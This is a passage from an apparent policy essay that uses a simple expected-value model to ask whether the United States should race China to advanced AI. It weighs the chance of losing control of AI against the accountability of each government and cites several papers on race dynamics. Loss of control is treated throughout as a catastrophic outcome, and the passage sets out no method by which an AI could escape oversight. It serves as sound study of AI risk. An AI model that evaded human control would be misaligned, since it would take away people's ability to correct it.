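Difference = c × d × (1 − k) × (qC − qA)

With healthier American institutions (qA = 0.3), the difference is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.65, or about 0.137. This is equivalent to replacing a 14% chance of losing control with a 14% chance of accountable rule. With badly weakened institutions (qA = 0.7), the difference falls to 0.053. This weakening removes about three-fifths of the advantage of an American lead, but the advantage disappears only when qA reaches 0.95, the Chinese figure.

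Because the formula multiplies its factors, a low value for any of them makes the difference small. Someone who trusts American institutions (qA = 0.3) but puts the chance of a decisive lead at only 19% also gets 0.053. Two people with different views of American democracy can therefore both conclude that it matters little who wins.

### Whether racing is worth the risk

Suppose the United States has a 70% chance of leading if it doesn't race and a 90% chance if it does. With qA at 0.3, AI that stays under control is worth 0.71 on average if the United States leads and 0.515 if China does. Combining these gives:

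Without racing: 0.7 × 0.71 + 0.3 × 0.515 = 0.6515

With racing: 0.9 × 0.71 + 0.1 × 0.515 = 0.6905

Both figures still have to be multiplied by c, the chance of keeping control. Without racing, c is 0.7 and the result is 0.7 × 0.6515, or 0.456. Racing does better only if c stays above 0.456 ÷ 0.6905, or 66%, which is a drop of less than about 4 percentage points. If qA is 0.7, the limit is about 1.8 points.

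| qA | Difference between the two leads | Largest fall in c that racing can justify |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 5.2 points |
| 0.3 | 0.137 | 4.0 points |
| 0.5 | 0.095 | 3.0 points |
| 0.7 | 0.053 | 1.8 points |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Even if the American government were certain to remain accountable, racing would be justified only if the risk it added, c, were less than about five percentage points. Nobody can measure c precisely enough to tell a government whether it is two points or six, because experts disagree widely about the dangers of AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to disasters such as a permanent loss of control.

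A country can also win the race and end up worse off for having raced. If racing lowered c to 60%, the United States would have a 90% chance of leading, but the expected value would fall from 0.456 to 0.414. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* also distinguishes finishing ahead of China from being better off than without a race.

The gain from racing may also be smaller than 20 points. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would not make the United States lose its lead, partly because of its advantage in computing power. If a careful United States already had an 85% chance of leading, racing would be worthwhile only if it lowered c by less than 1 point with qA at 0.3, or by less than half a point with qA at 0.7. If China responded by racing just as hard, racing would increase the danger and might not raise the American chance of leading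 at all.

*An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing* reached a more favourable answer with a similar calculation. Its author valued extinction at 0, an American victory in a race at 0.95 and a Chinese one at 0.8, and put the risk of extinction at 10% if the United States won and 20% if China did. An American victory is then worth 0.855 on average and a Chinese one 0.64. If the United States stood aside, China could take more care, and its AI would be worth about 0.72. On these figures, racing is better than standing aside if the United States has more than about a 38% chance of winning. Trying to set up a joint international project would be better than racing with a 20% chance of success, but not with a 10% chance.

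That result depends on assuming that refusing to race means giving up the lead. As one reader of the post objected, few people who want to pause AI development propose this. The author also used a 10% risk for an American victory, although their own estimate was about 55%. But the post's case for racing doesn't require much faith in American institutions, since the author gave a 35% chance that the Americans in charge of the AI would take all power for themselves.

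Another argument for racing is that the danger will exist anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals who must decide when to deploy an AI that could ruin both of them. Each suffers the same loss from ruin whoever deploys first, so the size of that loss doesn't affect the choice between going first and letting the rival go first. Similarly, in the simple model, if c is the same whether or not the United States races, racing is the better choice whenever qA is below qC, even if c is only 5%.

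Tan assumes that the race has already begun and that the rival will deploy in any case. He contrasts this with a model by researchers at RAND, an American think tank, in which the rivals have not yet chosen. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the harm from losing control outweighs the advantage of going first. The exact size of the catastrophe therefore matters less than whether American restraint could still influence China.

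### When a Chinese lead would be better

If qA is below qC, two changes to the assumptions can make the difference negative.

The first objection is that unaccountable American rule might be worse than unaccountable Chinese rule. A president who had seized power in a country used to elections might need more repression to keep it, or might fight more wars abroad. If qA is 0.7 and unaccountable Chinese rule is worth 0.4, a Chinese lead becomes better when unaccountable American rule is worth less than about 0.19. If qA is 0.3, unaccountable American rule would have to be worth less than −0.9, which is far worse than losing control of the AI. The objection is therefore strong only for someone who already thinks American democracy is likely to fail.

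The other is that a party so intent on keeping power might be more likely to keep control of the AI, a possibility that *China won't win the AI race* considers. Suppose the chance of keeping control is 85% under a Chinese lead and 70% under an American one:

Chinese lead: 0.85 × 0.515 = 0.438

American lead with qA at 0.7: 0.7 × 0.59 = 0.413

American lead with qA at 0.3: 0.7 × 0.71 = 0.497

A Chinese lead is slightly better than an American lead with weak institutions, but clearly worse than an American lead with healthier ones. To match an American lead with healthier institutions, China would need a 96.5% chance of keeping control.

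The opposite assumption is at least as plausible, because the United States is probably quicker to notice a dangerous AI. If China had a 60% chance of keeping control, its lead would be worth 0.309, and the American advantage with qA at 0.7 would roughly double, to 0.104. Ten percentage points in the chance of keeping control thus matter about as much as the whole difference between the two governments when American institutions are weak. A comparison of the two countries should therefore consider the care their laboratories take as well as the freedom of their elections.

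### Avoiding the worst outcome

Expected value allows a government to take a small extra risk of catastrophe if the likely gain is large enough. With qA at 0.3, a race that lowered c from 70% to 68% would raise the expected value from 0.456 to 0.470. But if losing control meant that everyone died, the extra two percentage points of risk would mean about 160 million more deaths on average. Many people would say that no government may risk everyone's lives, least of all for an advantage over a rival.

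They might prefer a rule that avoids the worst case. Rawls's version compares only the worst result of each choice. It can't decide anything here either, because people might lose control of the AI with or without a race. A more useful version is to choose whatever makes the worst result least likely. Under this version, only c matters. Racing is wrong if it makes losing control any more likely, and the state of American democracy is irrelevant unless it affects safety.

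Deep uncertainty is the best reason for such caution. Tan cites work by the economist Martin Weitzman and others that supports strong precautions when nobody knows how likely or how bad a catastrophe would be, because ordinary expected-value calculations fail. But someone following the rule would have to reject an extra risk of one in a million even if accepting it would prevent a permanent dictatorship.

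The rule also leads to opposite conclusions for people who fear different things. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is worse than extinction would give k a negative value and try to minimize the chance of tyranny. With qA at 0.3, that chance is 10.5% under an American lead (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) and 33% under a Chinese one, so this person would want the United States to race. They would also have to count a greater chance of losing control as a benefit, because AI that nobody controls can't serve a dictator.

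A better compromise is to keep the averages but count loss of control as much worse than the other outcomes. If loss of control is worth −1 instead of 0, the largest fall in c that racing can justify drops from 4 points to 1.6 when qA is 0.3, and from 1.8 points to 0.7 when qA is 0.7. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, and that this would make the case against racing stronger than it is in their own payoff tables.

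Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, build this into a model of two countries that can either race or pause. Racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing country wins. A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe can cost more than 1, unlike in the earlier race model of Armstrong and colleagues. For two equally capable countries competing for a prize that goes entirely to the winner, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give three results:

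- If a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times what a safe victory is worth, both countries race.
- If it costs between 1.6 and 8.9 times as much, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, but will race if it expects the other to race.
- If it costs more than 8.9 times as much, each will pause whatever the other does.

Anyone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as victory is good should therefore want their country to pause even if its rival doesn't. But governments act on how bad they believe a catastrophe would be, and Roussel and colleagues recognise that most of today's competition is still a race.

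### Objections to the model

The most obvious objection is that the probabilities are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If c ranges from 0.3 to 0.95, d from 0.1 to 0.9, k from 0 to 0.8 and qA from 0.1 to 0.9, the difference between the two leads ranges from 0.0003 to 0.73. One reader of *China won't win the AI race* grants that carefully chosen numbers can produce an argument for racing, but calls the argument sloppy and says that people who accept it should still regret the race and try to end it by agreement.

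Arguments made without numbers also rely on guesses. Someone who says that the United States must win no matter what is assuming something about c, d, k and both values of q. Writing the assumptions down lets other people change them, and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives readers sliders to do this in a related model. The size of the answer is unreliable, but its sign is more robust. If k and c are the same for both countries, the difference stays positive throughout the range above because qA is always below qC.

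The model also allows only two kinds of government after a decisive lead, but a country could keep its elections and lose its independent courts, or share power with the heads of a few companies. Another simplification is that the model counts a non-decisive lead as equally good whoever holds it, which is especially doubtful for people in other countries. A Brazilian might value such a lead at 0.65 if China held it and 0.5 if the United States did, because of American wars and sanctions. That would cancel the whole American advantage if qA is 0.7 and leave about 0.084 of the advantage if qA is 0.3.

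A more serious problem is that the factors are not independent. AI that rapidly improves itself is more likely to give one country a decisive lead, but it is also harder to control. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, with d at 0.9 and c at 0.5 if progress is fast, and d at 0.1 and c at 0.9 if it is slow. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.7, but the chance of a decisive lead with the AI under control falls from 35% to 27%. With qA at 0.3, the difference between the two leads shrinks from 0.137 to 0.105.

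Keeping AI under human control can also make tyranny easier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that evidence against an AI takeover may also be evidence that the danger of people misusing AI is greater. Better control could therefore raise both c and qA.

Racing could raise qA, since it encourages secrecy and puts the AI in fewer hands. If it raised qA from 0.3 to more than about 0.44, the United States would be better off not racing, even if racing didn't increase the danger of losing control. If qA were already 0.7, a rise to 0.76 would be enough.
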